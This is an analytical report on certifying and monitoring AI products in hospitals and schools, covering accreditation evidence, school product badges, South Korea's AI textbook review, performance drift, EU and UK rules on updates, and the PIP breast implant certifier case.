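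| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, while patients gave slightly better ratings to state-inspected ones. Accredited hospitals also had fewer deaths from medical conditions, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. The p-value of 0.03 was above the threshold of 0.0125, which the researchers had set to account for making four main comparisons. They concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, but the result is also compatible with a small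 benefit. Deaths and readmissions did not differ significantly between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by a competitor.

The surgeon Pellegrini (2019) objected in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital, while the Joint Commission accredited 216 major teaching hospitals. Major teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing records the researchers used don't show how ill patients were on arrival. Adjusting for size and teaching status can't fully correct for this because one group has no major teaching hospitals.

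Pellegrini also calculated that the difference in mortality, applied to more than three million patients, amounts to 12,000 fewer deaths at accredited hospitals. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that valid comparisons between the groups are impossible. If he is right about that, nobody can credit the 12,000 fewer deaths to accreditation. The hospitals' resources could also bias the comparison the other way, in favor of accredited hospitals. According to Advisory Board (2018), Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, noted that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expect them to do better anyway.

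Other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. No study concluded that accreditation did harm overall. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell at South Korean hospitals after they gained accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, which avoids the problem of differences between hospitals, but treatment may have improved over those years for other reasons.

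*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals in the weeks around unannounced Joint Commission inspections. Patients admitted during the inspections were less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the three weeks before or after, and mortality returned to its earlier level once the inspectors had left. Staff were probably more careful while inspectors were present. Radiologists might similarly read X-rays that an AI tool has not flagged more carefully during an assessor's visit, then go back to skimming them afterward.

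### Why AI certificates could do better or worse

Lam and colleagues compared private accreditation with state inspection. The state agencies visited every year without warning, more often than the private accreditors had to, so the study can't establish how hospitals would fare without inspection. Because no American authority routinely inspects hospitals' use of AI, an AI certificate could make more difference than hospital accreditation did.

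Mortality is also too coarse a measure to show some of what such a certificate might achieve. For example, radiologists at the two hypothetical hospitals used identical X-ray software but found 97 and 94 of every 100 collapsed lungs. If each hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs a year, the second finds six fewer. A certificate that led it to retrain its radiologists would be valuable to those six patients, but it would barely change the death rate of a hospital that admits thousands.

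Hospital inspectors check many practices that researchers have studied for decades, such as how staff prevent infections, but there is much less research on which ways of governing AI protect patients. An assessor can confirm that a hospital's AI committee meets every month without knowing whether it catches bad products before the hospital buys them or approves everything vendors send.

### Digital Promise's badge for school products

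Schools face a confusing number of badges. Suppliers can apply for more than 150 product certifications for educational technology, according to Government Technology's *Digital Promise Announces AI Product Certification Program*. Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, issues six of them, including one called Responsibly Designed AI, which it launched in April 2025. Unlike the Joint Commission's certificate, this one goes to a product. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* sets out five requirements:

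- a public privacy policy that explains what personal data the product collects, what the company does with it and who else gets it;
- a public security policy, with a plan for data breaches;
- documents on how the company looks for bias and reduces it, with two examples of bias that it found and corrected, and a way for users to report bias through the product;
- labels on AI-generated content that users might think a person had written;
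- a way for teachers or other users to override at least one of the AI's decisions or recommendations.

Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* explains that the company submits evidence, which Digital Promise's own experts assess. The badge expires after two years, and the company can then reapply.

The demand for two examples of bias is useful because a company that has never looked for bias will struggle to produce them, but the company chooses the examples. The essay company could describe how it corrected low scores for Spanish and Arabic speakers and still have a product that marks down Japanese speakers. The last requirement is also easy to satisfy, since a maths tutoring product could meet it by letting teachers change which exercise comes next but not the level at which it places a pupil.

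The first two requirements call for public policies. Suppliers in the EDDS Institute's audit could usually produce these, even when they had no evidence of acting on them. A reviewer who sees only submitted documents would probably not notice the missing evidence.

None of the five requirements concerns accuracy or learning. A tutor that gave wrong answers, or one that left pupils worse at maths as GPT Base did in the Turkish trial, could meet all of them. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI Certified Products* explains that the certification is not an endorsement of products or their efficacy and is meant to help educators narrow down what to try out. A school that uses the badge this way will still run a pilot before it buys, because the badge is not proof that the product works.

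### Shared checks in Australia and standards in England

In Australia, the buyers' side organises the assessment. Education Services Australia, a non-profit company owned by the country's education ministers, runs Safer Technologies 4 Schools, a common assessment of digital products for schools in Australia and New Zealand. Suppliers answer detailed questions about security, privacy and online safety, including some about AI features, and assessors review the answers and supporting evidence. Education authorities can then use one assessment instead of each sending the supplier its own questionnaire.

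In ISO/IEC's terms, this is closer to a second-party assessment than to certification, because the assessor's owners are responsible for many of the schools that use the products. The assessor therefore has less reason than a commercial certifier to please suppliers, but it also relies heavily on what they submit. It focuses on whether a product is safe to use, so schools have to find out for themselves whether students learn from it.

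England's Department for Education has instead published standards for generative AI products, which it issued in January 2025 and revised a year later. They deal much more directly with how the software interacts with a child. For example, a product should filter harmful content throughout a conversation and alert staff when a pupil may be at risk. The revised version also addresses pupils' emotional dependence on chatbots and the danger that pupils will rely on the software instead of thinking for themselves, as seems to have happened with GPT Base.

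The English standards come with no certificate, so when a supplier says its AI tutor meets them, a head teacher has to decide whether to believe it. The obvious improvement would be for assessors from a body like Australia's to check products against requirements like England's. The assessors would also have to run their own tests, such as posing as a distressed 12-year-old for half an hour, because asking a supplier about filtering is not enough.

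### South Korea's textbook review

South Korea went further than any of these schemes by requiring AI products to get official approval before they could count as textbooks. In August 2024, 21 applicants submitted 146 AI textbooks for review, according to The Asia Business Daily's *146 AI Textbooks Submitted for Review... Final Selection in November*. The books taught mathematics, English and computing, and adapted lessons to each pupil. Two public institutions reviewed them, one responsible for the curriculum and examinations and the other for science education.

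On 29 November the education ministry announced that 76 of the 146 textbooks had passed, all from 12 of the applicants. Experts and teachers had reviewed the content and the technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics*. The Korea Times' *76 AI-based digital textbooks certified for classroom use for first time* (2024) reports that schools could choose among the approved books from March 2025 and use them alongside paper ones.

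A failure rate of 48% is good evidence that the reviewers were willing to say no. It also gives buyers a fact that the American schemes do not offer in their announcements, because a list of successful applicants looks the same whether the certifier rejected half of those who applied or none. (A high failure rate can also mean that the applicants were in a hurry, and these had a fixed deadline.)

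The review took only 100 days from the last submission to the result, too little time to try the books in classrooms for a school year and measure what pupils learned. The ministry had some evidence from earlier classes with AI teaching software. Among 1,049 pupils, the average score for using learning strategies rose from 3.55 to 3.86, and the average for managing their own learning rose from 3.59 to 3.71. These modest improvements in how pupils study don't show whether they got better at mathematics or English, and without a comparison group, the improvements are hard to attribute to the software.

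The approved AI textbooks had official status for less than a year. On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly narrowed the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). The change made them ordinary teaching material, which schools could still use, but government funding ended. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported that the share of schools applying for them would probably fall to 2% or 3%.

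The decision was political and did not follow from a new finding about the 76 products. The textbooks had been a flagship policy of the previous government. AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* recounts that the new ruling party passed the change on its own, and that the acting president had vetoed an earlier version. The companies had paid to develop the books for a market that depended on an official status, which the review could not protect. Companies elsewhere may hesitate to pay for a demanding assessment if a change of government can make the result worthless. Evidence that pupils learned more from the approved books might have made them harder to downgrade.

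### How much vetting a badge saves

The best argument for school badges is that they avoid duplicated work. If 200 school districts each spent 40 hours properly vetting the same tutoring product, they would spend 8,000 hours in total. A single assessor could spend 400 hours on it, go into far more depth than any district could, and still save 95% of the time. Small districts would gain most, because many have nobody who can judge a security policy or an analysis of bias.

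In practice, Denver's school district, which helped to test the Digital Promise scheme, saves only part of the 40 hours because it still carries out its own reviews. It calls the badge a valuable data point in those reviews, which is a sensible way to use it. A small district without reviewers might save all 40 hours by accepting the badge in place of a review, but it would then be relying on the badge for things that nobody checked, such as whether the answers are right.

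The argument is even weaker for small hospitals. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that Joint Commission leaders designed their certification to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. But it requires a hospital to show that it vets and monitors products well, which adds work for a hospital with 25 beds and one IT manager. Such a hospital needs someone else to test X-ray software on patients like its own. The Joint Commission's certification does not vet products, and URAC's accreditation of developers does not fill this gap either.

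The hospital certificate may still be useful inside the organisation. Healthcare Dive cites surveys in which more than 80% of American doctors used AI at work but only 27% of clinicians knew how their organisation governed it. If applying for a certificate forces a hospital to tell its nurses its AI rules, patients could benefit without ever hearing of the certificate.

### Whether certificates reduce harm

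An organisation with four years of AI governance is the kind that would volunteer for a three-week assessment. If mostly careful hospitals apply, certified hospitals will have fewer accidents with AI than others, even if the certificate changes nothing. TRUSTe's privacy seal seems to have attracted careless companies instead. Either pattern makes it misleading to judge a certificate by comparing its holders with everyone else. A badge held mostly by careful companies can still help a hospital choose between two suppliers, but it will do little to help a government make careless companies safer.

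Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these AI certificates has reduced harm to patients or pupils. The health schemes are too new for that. Digital Promise's badge is older, but it does not require collecting data on what happens to pupils. So far there are only individual reports of changed practice, such as the rules RediMinds wrote for its employees.

The American College of Radiology could do better with its pilot if more than ten sites volunteer. It could choose the first ten by lot and use the rest as a comparison group until their turn comes. Because all the sites would be volunteers and the choice would be random, the two groups should be about equally careful to begin with, although ten is a small number. Deaths would be too rare to be a useful measure, so the college could instead measure how many findings radiologists miss on the images that the software leaves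 unflagged, and how long each site takes to notice when a tool's error rate rises.

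## What happens after the certificate is issued

A certificate for X-ray software is based on tests of one version, using images collected from certain hospitals up to a certain date. This approach works well for products such as kettles, because the kettles sold are the same as the one tested. But the X-ray company may retrain its software six months later. A supplier can replace the language model inside a school tutor without any action by the company that sells the tutor. Unmodified software can also perform worse when the patients or pupils change.

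### Performance drift

A decline in a model's performance over time is usually called performance drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, which concerns a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration, names two main causes: shifts in patients' characteristics and changes in how common the predicted outcome is. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* separates dataset drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the inputs come to mean something different. New X-ray machines can cause dataset drift. The essay software could undergo both at once if applicants start writing with chatbots, because the essays would become more polished and polish would no longer be a sign that the applicant can write.

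Early in the coronavirus pandemic, hospitals' patients and their symptoms changed abruptly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that one sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% and staff temporarily switched it off. The extra alerts probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time. The increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate, since some of the new patients were dangerously ill with an infection. Hospitals hardly needed a monitoring system to detect this change, because the pandemic was obvious and alerts are easy to count.

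A gradual rise in missed cases is much harder to see. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients a year with a collapsed lung, and the X-ray software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. In an average month the software would miss about three cases instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if radiologists recorded every miss, the hospital would need three to six months to be reasonably sure something was wrong.

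A provider that pooled records from 20 such hospitals could be sure within a month that the software had got worse, if it had got worse at all of them. If only one hospital had bought new machines, the pooled miss rate would rise from 10% to 10.5%, and the provider would probably not notice. Somebody therefore also has to check each hospital separately. According to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, so a tool can stay in use while it gets worse unnoticed.

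The AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and requires the hospital to monitor the system according to the instructions. In practice, the hospital has the patients' results, but the people who can interpret them work for the provider. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that its participants commonly experienced drift. A contract that names the person who checks the figures each month would partly settle who is responsible for monitoring.

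### When the provider changes the product

Under both device law and Annex VII of the AI Act, a provider has to tell its notified body before it makes certain changes, broadly those that could affect safety, compliance or the product's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to reassess the product or add a supplement to the certificate. The provider has to know about a change before it can report it, which is harder when a supplier retrains the model than when its own engineers do. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. A sensible provider would use that agreement to obtain advance notice of every update and the right to stay on the old version for a while.

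Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Offering the X-ray software for children would qualify, and retraining it might qualify if the new version performed worse. A hospital that substantially modifies the software, perhaps by retraining it on its own images, takes over the provider's duties.

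Article 43(4) does not cover drift, because drift happens without anyone modifying the system. It also adds little outside scrutiny in education, because the essay company decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, repeats its own assessment.

Deciding whether a change is substantial can be difficult even for professionals. In February 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, asked developers, clinicians and regulators to try out a draft flowchart for making this decision. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not the agency's policy. Participants agreed that moving from adults to children was probably significant. They disagreed about a product whose stated purpose already covered "all patients", since its maker could start using it on a new group without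 changing the stated purpose.

The participants also concluded that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. Moving a decimal point on the screen is a trivial edit, but it could lead a doctor to misread a result. Several small updates can together turn a product into something the assessor never examined, so the participants wanted manufacturers to track the cumulative effect. They could not say how much change makes it a new product.

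### Changes approved in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by getting approval for its future changes at the start. In the United States, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks a company to describe the changes it intends to make, the method it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application. It must apply again to make a change outside the plan.

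The X-ray company's plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on images from new hospitals, as long as sensitivity stays at 90% or above on a hidden test set and does not drop on images from any type of X-ray machine. The company has to run the test, keep the results and hold back any version that fails. The regulator has approved the method without seeing any of the versions it will produce, so a bad plan could let through a series of bad updates.

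The AI Act similarly does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. British law does not yet formally provide for such plans, although the MHRA supports them.

Dermosight, one of the products at the British workshop, shows how a plan can benefit patients. Made by DeepX AI, it helps pharmacies decide which patients with suspicious skin lesions need to see a specialist. British data sets contain few images of darker skin, so such software may work less well for patients with darker skin. A plan could let the company retrain the product as better images become available, instead of leaving a known weakness in place until the next full assessment. The participants liked this idea but warned that artificially generated images could make bias worse. They also thought no plan should cover a change whose effects the company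 cannot monitor.

### Audits and incident reports

At present a notified body audits a device maker at least once a year. It must also make unannounced visits, a rule that followed the PIP breast implant scandal. These surveillance audits rely on the certifier to notice problems. If a fault begins at a random time and only a yearly audit will find it, it will last six months on average. A yearly auditor of the school tutor would find that pupils had used four different models since the last visit.

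Incident reports are supposed to be faster. Under the AI Act, a hospital or school that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, which must report it to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Medical devices mostly follow their own reporting rules, with similar deadlines. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, the part most likely to matter for admissions software.

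None of this happens unless somebody recognises the incident. If a patient with a collapsed lung waits four hours because the software left the image at the bottom of the list, the hospital may blame a busy night. An applicant with an unfairly low essay score sees only a rejection letter. Incident reports are useful for sudden, visible failures but a poor way to discover that a product has become slightly worse for everyone.

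### Suspension and withdrawal

If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the AI Act's requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline it sets. It must also inform the other notified bodies and the authority that supervises it. National authorities have separate powers to order a product off the market. Because the provider is its client, a notified body has a financial reason to keep extending the deadline.

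Suspending a certificate does not switch off software that a hospital already uses. Under the Act, a hospital that has reason to think a system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Stopping is easier if the hospital has prepared for it. Participants in the MHRA workshop discussed returning to an earlier version, switching to another AI product or working without AI. They doubted that working without AI was always realistic, because staffing and working practices change once a tool is in place. A hospital with the X-ray software could keep its old list, sorted by order of arrival, one click away and use it for a day every few months.

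### A tutor that changes four times a year

Suppose a company sells a school maths tutor built on another company's language model. The supplier releases a new model every three months, and a full assessment of the tutor takes four. (The AI Act does not require an outsider to assess such a product, so the certificate would be voluntary.)

With full reassessment, the certificate for each version arrives a month after the supplier releases the next version. If the supplier keeps old models available, pupils always use a model four to seven months old. If it withdraws each model when the next appears, pupils never use a certified version. At an estimated €25,500 each, four assessments a year would cost the essay company €102,000, about a tenth of its sales. The delay may also be bad for pupils, since new models are often better.

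A fixed regression test checks whether an update has made the product worse. Suppose the certified version gives away the answer in 4% of conversations in which a pupil pleads for it. Before each release, the company runs 1,000 such conversations and holds the new model back if it gives away the answer in more than 5% of them. The test will wrongly reject the model about one time in 20 if the true rate is still 4%, and wrongly pass it about one time in ten if the true rate has risen to 6%. The process might take a week.

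The limit must be measured against the version the certifier examined. If it allowed each model to be one percentage point worse than the last, the tutor could go from 4% to 8% in a year and pass every time. A fixed test also gets less useful with age, because pupils find new ways to plead and the company learns what is in the test. Changing the test cases solves that problem but makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

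With continuous monitoring, the company releases the model immediately and checks what it does. Suppose pupils have 50,000 conversations a week with the tutor, and reviewers read a random 200. An update raises the share of conversations in which the tutor gives away the answer from 4% to 10%. If 15 bad conversations in a week set off an alarm, the reviewers have a 90% chance of catching the problem in the first week, and they should have less than one false alarm in a school year. By the end of that week, though, the tutor will have given away about 3,000 more answers than usual.

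Monitoring works much less well for rare events. Suppose a pupil mentions abuse in one conversation out of 10,000, or about five a week, and the new model ignores half of them. The reviewers' 200 conversations have only a 2% chance of including one of these disclosures. A filter could look for them, but one that runs on a similar language model may overlook the same ones as the tutor. A regression test with 20 scripted disclosures would almost certainly expose the fault before any child used the new model.

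| | Full reassessment | Fixed test with agreed limits | Monitoring with power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before pupils get the new model | Four months | About a week | None |
| Who must notice a fault | The certifier | The company, using the certifier's test | Reviewers, with reports from schools |
| What they do | Refuse the certificate | Hold back the update | Return to the old model or switch the tutor off |
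| Main weakness | The result comes too late | Misses faults that nobody thought to test | Pupils meet the fault first; rare faults stay hidden |

The best arrangement for this tutor would be one full assessment at the start, a regression test before every change of model, and monitoring afterwards. The certifier should repeat the full assessment every few years, and whenever the company changes what the tutor is for or who uses it. The company would also need a contract that keeps the old model available for several weeks after each change, so that it could switch back.

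Regulators may not accept this for medical products. Participants in the British workshop thought that, for a tool that summarises patients' notes, a new version of the underlying language model would usually fall outside a change plan. They have a point, since a new model can alter everything the product does. But if every new model required a full reassessment, the makers of such tools would have the same problem as the tutor company. Some participants preferred a targeted review, which could take weeks and examine the regression results and a sample of new cases.

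### The UK's National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. After hearing from more than 12,000 clinicians and patients, the Commission reported on 10 September 2026 and made 44 recommendations. It mainly argued that regulators should follow an AI product throughout its use and rely less on a single assessment before sale. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* notes that 65% of respondents to its earlier research wanted more done about monitoring after sale.

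The Commission wants the regulator to provide a way to authorise changes in advance, because it thinks the present rules make it difficult to keep a model up to date. The regulator should also match monitoring to a device's risks and be able to identify which version of an AI device a hospital is using (Robinson, 2026, *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*). Without knowing the version, nobody can tell whether a cluster of missed collapsed lungs began with an update. The Commission recommends fines for manufacturers that break the rules. It is also concerned that many companies declare their own AI products to be in the lowest risk class, which requires no outside assessment.

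Manufacturers would report on their products' performance more regularly and have a process for reporting a decline. This could be the most useful of the recommendations, because a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% may never produce an event that anyone recognises as an incident.

Hospitals and other health services would have to show that they are ready to use a product safely, with help from national tools. Their contracts with manufacturers would specify which risks each side controls. The Commission does not want front-line staff to carry the whole burden once a product is in use. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. Her members benefit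 from that view, but it would be unreasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for an update that nobody told them about.

Another proposal would let a few well-prepared hospitals use a promising product under close supervision while its maker gathers the evidence for full authorisation. This would suit the X-ray software, since those hospitals could record what happened to the patients it did not flag. The arrangement would be less safe if the temporary permission kept being renewed because hospitals had come to depend on the product.

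The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). By the end of December, the agency is due to publish draft guidance on managing changes. Next year it is due to consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. A timetable for the other recommendations should follow by spring 2027. The government has also funded three more years of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for trying out rules on real products, and its next phase will focus on monitoring products after sale.

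Acceptance commits the government to very little until that timetable appears. Some products will also remain outside the system. HTN points out that, under current MHRA guidance, software intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review may not be a medical device. If it isn't, its supplier can replace the underlying model without any of these controls, even though a summary that leaves out an allergy could hurt a patient.

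### Certificates without an expiry date

The EU is considering fewer scheduled checks. Device certificates now last at most five years, after which the notified body has to recertify the product. In COM(2025) 1023, the European Commission proposes to remove this limit and have notified bodies review devices periodically, in proportion to their risk, while the certificates remain valid.

Other parts of the proposal would change the checks in between:

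- Surveillance audits would take place every two years if there were no safety issues, and could be remote.
- Unannounced audits would need a specific cause.
- For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies would no longer have to examine the technical documentation of sample products as a routine part of surveillance.
- Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents, except those involving death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a threat to public health.

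The proposal would also sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without telling the notified body, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body could agree on a predetermined change control plan. This is an improvement for AI, because an X-ray company would know in advance how to treat each update.

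Less frequent audits would free a lot of assessors' time. Suppose a notified body visits each of 500 companies once a year, and each visit takes an assessor three days. Visiting every two years instead would save 750 days a year, enough for about 60 new assessments of 100 hours each. If 2% of the companies develop a fault each year that only an audit would find, those ten faults would each last six months longer on average. The body would be trading 60 more months of undetected faults for 60 more assessments, at a time when manufacturers may struggle to find an assessor. That seems a good trade for a company that has made the same syringe for 15 years.

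The trade-off is worse for AI, whose products change more often and can fail without anyone noticing. If the figure were 10% instead of 2%, the same saving would come with 300 months of undetected faults. The condition that there be no safety issues offers little protection, because a company that does not monitor its software will have no issues to report. The European Commission estimates that the simplification measures it could quantify would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives, so there is no matching estimate of how the lost checks might harm patients.

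Losing the five-year renewal matters least, since five years is far too long to wait before re-examining an AI product. Losing the routine examination of technical documentation matters more. Without it, an assessor could visit the X-ray company every two years, confirm that its procedures were in order and never look at the current version's test results, unless a periodic review required them.

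The EU could keep most of the savings by requiring data from AI companies in place of some visits. Each year the X-ray company would send its notified body the miss rate for every version in use, broken down by hospital and type of machine, with a list of the changes it had made. An assessor could check those figures in a day and visit without warning if they looked wrong or didn't arrive.

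## The record in medical devices and health record software

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone for more than seven years, even though a certifier visited it regularly. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants by the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked

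PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body under the EU's 1993 device law. TÜV had to evaluate PIP's quality system for designing, making and inspecting its implants. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, TÜV also had to examine the design file, which named a gel from the American supplier NuSil. TÜV approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). TÜV certified the design in March 2004 and again in May 2009. Criminal investigators found that PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002, so both design certificates described a product that PIP was not consistently making.

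Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV assessed PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every assessment in advance, and never physically inspected an implant. PIP's employees hid the industrial gel when they heard that an audit was coming, and the company deleted records of buying the gel from its purchasing database.

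The French court found that PIP did not falsify its database entries for the approved gel, though Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it did falsify invoices to make its purchases look normal. The database entries showed that purchases of the gel fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The auditors said they had checked the purchasing department, so they could have compared gel purchases with implant production.

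TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many raw materials, including other silicones from NuSil, and could have been using up old stock. Reports of ruptured implants gave no warning either. TÜV cited a French government report that put PIP's cumulative rupture rate at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, which was average for the industry. The rate rose only at the end of 2009. *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (TÜV Rheinland, 2023) adds that PIP also deceived the health authorities, and that a notified body's role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud.

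Old stock might explain a month without purchases, but it does not explain a year of heavy production well. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered. An assessor of X-ray software can similarly ask a few hospitals which version they are running and compare their answers with the provider's list of assessed versions. To hide the release of a retrained model, a provider would then have to falsify the hospitals' records as well as its own.

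### The duty to look

Because PIP went bankrupt in 2010, many women sued the certifier, TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000. Germany's federal court asked the EU's highest court what the device law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. Four months later the German court rejected Schmitt's claim, finding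 no grounds to conclude that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before her operation.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV could have found such evidence, other than from public sources, if it had no duty to make unannounced visits. Under this rule, a certifier that examines little will find little evidence and so have few further duties.

French courts applied the same rule and disagreed with one another for years.

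| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable; about €3,000 in interim damages for each claimant |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Overturns the 2013 judgment |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable in a second case, with over 20,000 claimants |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashes the 2015 judgment and sends the first case to Paris |
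| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable in the second case |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable in the first case, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upholds the finding of fault in the second case; sends compensation to Lyon |

The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence based its second judgment on the mismatch between gel and implants. It held that a proper check would have shown the mismatch over several years and led to unannounced inspections, which would have exposed the fraud. The Paris judges rejected several hundred claims. TÜV's lawyer said in a press release quoted by Le Quotidien du Médecin that even partial liability contradicted both the EU ruling and a January 2021 Versailles judgment.

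In 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and that TÜV had failed in its duties. But it set aside the compensation order because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had held TÜV liable for implants sold since April 2001, which was before the fraud began and before the November 2004 audit at which they thought TÜV should have noticed it. Three months before the ruling, lawyers for 13 women had announced awards averaging €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

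Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, France's highest court had settled that TÜV Rheinland was at fault, but not how much it owed or to whom. TÜV pointed out that the Lyon judgments could also be appealed. Such a long delay probably weakens liability as a deterrent to lenient certification, because the managers responsible may have retired before any damages are due.

### What the EU changed after PIP

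The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 addressed several of these failures. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they must test a sample or check the manufacturing process. Their surveillance of class III devices must also include testing essential materials and, where appropriate, comparing the quantities bought or produced with the number of finished devices, a check that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

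To keep auditors from becoming too familiar with their clients, the regulation also generally bars a lead auditor from attending audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for potential claims, so that victims have something to claim against if a company goes bankrupt, as PIP did. Patients with implants receive a card identifying the device, because many women in 2010 could not find out whether PIP had made theirs.

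Patients who want to sue a notified body still depend on national law. The rule on unannounced visits may not last, because the Commission's pending proposal would allow them only for a specific cause, which is close to the position in the Schmitt ruling. Under such a rule, an auditor would have needed a reason for suspicion before visiting PIP unannounced.

Some of these rules have no obvious equivalent for software. An AI model that analyzes X-rays has no materials to weigh, and the provider can replace it overnight without buying anything. The nearest substitute is probably a record the provider does not control, such as a hospital's log of version numbers.

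### Devices approved first in Europe

The PIP case was one extreme fraud, so it is weak evidence of how well notified bodies assess honest companies. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues studied a broader sample in *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (*BMJ*, 2016). They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010.

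Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, including 103 that never gained American approval, 62 (27%) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for factors such as treatment type and company size, the researchers found a hazard ratio of 2.9, meaning that at any given time, a device approved first in Europe was nearly three times as likely to have its first alert or recall. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2) because the American group had only 11 events.

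Earlier approval complicates the comparison. A device that reaches Europeans two years before Americans has two more years for doctors to discover faults, and its first users can't learn from anyone else's experience. The company may then correct the design before applying in the United States. Statistical adjustment can account for time on the market, but not fully for the effects of entering one market before the other.

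The devices may also have differed from the start. Europe required less clinical evidence at the time, so a company with a novel and uncertain design had good reason to launch it there, while a company with strong trial results could apply to either regulator. Adjusting for broad categories such as "cardiovascular" does not remove that difference.

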